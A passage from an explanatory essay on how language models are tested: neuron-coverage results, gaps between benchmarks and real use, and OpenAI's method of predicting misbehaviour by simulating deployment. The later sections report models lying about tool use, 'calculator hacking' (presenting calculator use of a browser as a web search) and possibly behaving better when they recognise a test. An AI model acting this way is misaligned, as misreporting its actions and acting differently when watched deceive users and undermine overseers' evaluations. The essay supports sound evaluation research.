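The result most favourable to neuron coverage is for decoder-only models at a threshold of 0.75, where error-causing changes added more than twice as much coverage as harmless ones, a statistically significant difference. But the error-causing texts came from procedures that keep changing a text until the answer is wrong. They may therefore have differed more from the originals than the harmless texts did, which could explain some of the gap.

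The rises of about 20 points for the two measures based on training ranges probably have a simpler explanation in the number of texts used. The paper mentions sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000. Suppose that 5,000 training texts set each neuron's range and that the 5,000 test texts are of the same kind. A neuron's highest output among all 10,000 texts is then equally likely to come from either group, so about half of the neurons should exceed their range by chance. Strong activation coverage for the ordinary texts was between 45% and 50%. With 10,000 test texts, the expected figure would be two thirds. If 120,000 training texts had set the ranges, 5,000 test texts would exceed them for only 4% of neurons. These scores may therefore depend mainly on how many texts set the range.

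### Diversity and the search for errors

Coverage was better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared coverage for 5,000 different texts, 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small subset of them, and a larger set of such copies. The different texts should score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarising, or 44 of 55 in total (the paper prints 56). At a threshold of 0.75, BERT's coverage was 83.0% for the different texts, 74.6% for the larger set of copies and 65.7% for the smaller one. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or low thresholds.

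In a second comparison, 5,000 texts from two classes should score higher than 5,000 from one class, which should score higher than 2,500 from one class. This order held in 30 of 33 combinations.

These are among the best recent results for neuron coverage, and they differ from the earlier finding that noisy copies of photographs could raise coverage more than different photographs did. That experiment, though, used ten times as many copies as different photographs. A tester could use coverage to notice that a test suite is mostly near-copies. Comparing the texts directly might show the same thing without access to the network, but neither method shows whether the texts resemble what users write.

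Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 altered ones and counted those that changed the model's answer:

| What guided the search | Errors per 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

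Plain neuron coverage added 15 errors, which could easily be chance. Using all three measures added 456 errors, or 4.56 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 3.35%). A random search would need about 12,900 texts instead of 10,000 to find as many. The guided search also took about 265 seconds longer, and more than two hours longer for translation and summarising, so random changes might find as many errors in the same time.

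These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and in most of the tasks the models only chose among two to four labels. The results for diversity were similar in models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect the same of larger models. But Ren and colleagues needed access to each model's internals, so they could not test the leading closed models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, still lists as open questions how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing and whether methods transfer to other models and tasks.

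### Benchmarks compared with real use

Testers have no domain to divide into scenarios, so instead of a list of uses they rely on catalogues of human work, benchmarks, and samples of real conversations. They can calculate a coverage score from each, but the score can be misleading.

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) compared the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report with data on more than four million prompts to the chatbot Claude. They sorted the most common tasks into six capabilities. The companies' benchmarks covered three: finding information, technical assistance and summarising. A wider search found benchmarks for generating text, but no widely adopted ones for reviewing a user's work or structuring data. Reviewing work was relevant to 58.9% of the use they examined, and structuring data to 4.0%.

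Use was also very concentrated. Of 35,014 tasks, 100 accounted for slightly over half of the prompts, and 500 accounted for nearly 80%. A short list of tasks can therefore cover most use, but the remaining fifth is spread over about 34,500 tasks. Because the full list describes occupations, a request for comfort after a bereavement has no obvious place in it.

*Agents* are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most tasks in both fields are digital. These figures measure coverage of the work Americans do, which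 may differ from what they ask AI to do.

Benchmarks with more tasks did not necessarily cover more domains. GDPval covered 47.8% of the domains with 220 tasks, while WebShop, a benchmark of online shopping, covered 8.7% with 12,251.

These scores also depend on very broad items. The percentages correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills, so a single task can cover all of "legal". *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses O\*NET's 41 work activities, but finds that 452 public benchmarks, ten times as many as Wang and colleagues used, cover only 24 of them (59%). One likely reason for the lower score is that Wang and colleagues counted digital tasks towards skills that people also use in physical work, while the other paper counts physical and managerial activities as uncovered.

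An activity can also count as covered when the tests assigned to it have little to do with it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* assigns 21 benchmarks to the activity "Assisting and Caring for Others", and nine of them are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

Narrower comparisons show similar gaps. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) reports that benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, whereas users want broader knowledge that they can apply. *TerminalWorld* (2026) built 1,530 tasks from recordings of people using the command line. Common work such as managing cloud infrastructure was severely underrepresented in the established benchmark, Terminal-Bench.

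### Whose conversations?

Real conversations are better evidence of use than a catalogue of jobs, but the mixture depends on where they come from. WildChat is a public collection from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share their chats. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot:

| Share of conversations | Copilot, least active users | Copilot, most active users | WildChat, least active users |
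|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |

A test suite drawn from WildChat would give creative writing several times the weight it has in Copilot use. *How2Everything* (2026) also finds that WildChat and another public collection differ systematically from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT.

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare uses that affect many people. OpenAI's models reach more than one billion active users, as CTV News reports. Suppose that a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and that one user in a million meets a certain situation each week, such as a particular medical emergency described in a misleading way. It then occurs about

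1,200,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,200 times a week,

or more than 60,000 times a year. The formula used for driving scenarios gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of including it at least once:

n = 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million users,

with a full week of conversations from each. A sample of 100,000 users would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Even in the larger sample, it might appear in one conversation among millions, and someone would still have to recognise that the reply was wrong.

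The user population also changes. CTV News reports that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February, and new users may ask for different things than earlier users did.

### Testing on recent conversations

OpenAI does not claim to have a complete list of uses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that tests a new model on a sample of recent use:

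1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and estimate how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare them with the estimates.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulating deployment largely splits coverage into "a sample-size problem" and "an auditing problem". Testers no longer have to imagine what users will ask, but they still have to recognise bad replies. The researchers used a list of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and an automated search for kinds not on the list, which can also be incomplete.

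A trial of the method used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests built from difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, the method did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Its worst estimate was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment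 and the real product, and less to changes in what users asked.

Real conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are, which matters only for systems that can recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the examples from traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results on a recognisable benchmark are weak evidence about real use, however many situations the benchmark includes.

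Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside developers and OpenAI's coding product from the sample. In a separate experiment on 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI had another model imitate software tools' responses so that the unreleased model could not damage real systems.

The method's main limitation is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore continues to use tests designed to provoke rare but serious harms.

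Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations instead to estimate rates of misbehaviour. The estimates were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates, even though the conversations were two to three years old. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains few long tasks that involve tools, and 3% of the sampled conversations consisted only of a greeting.

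Some failures become known only after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, calls them "unknown unknowns" and describes using AI models to find them from users' responses. A user's annoyed correction can reveal a mistake that no tester thought to look for. But a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, so this monitoring is likely to miss the most convincing mistakes.
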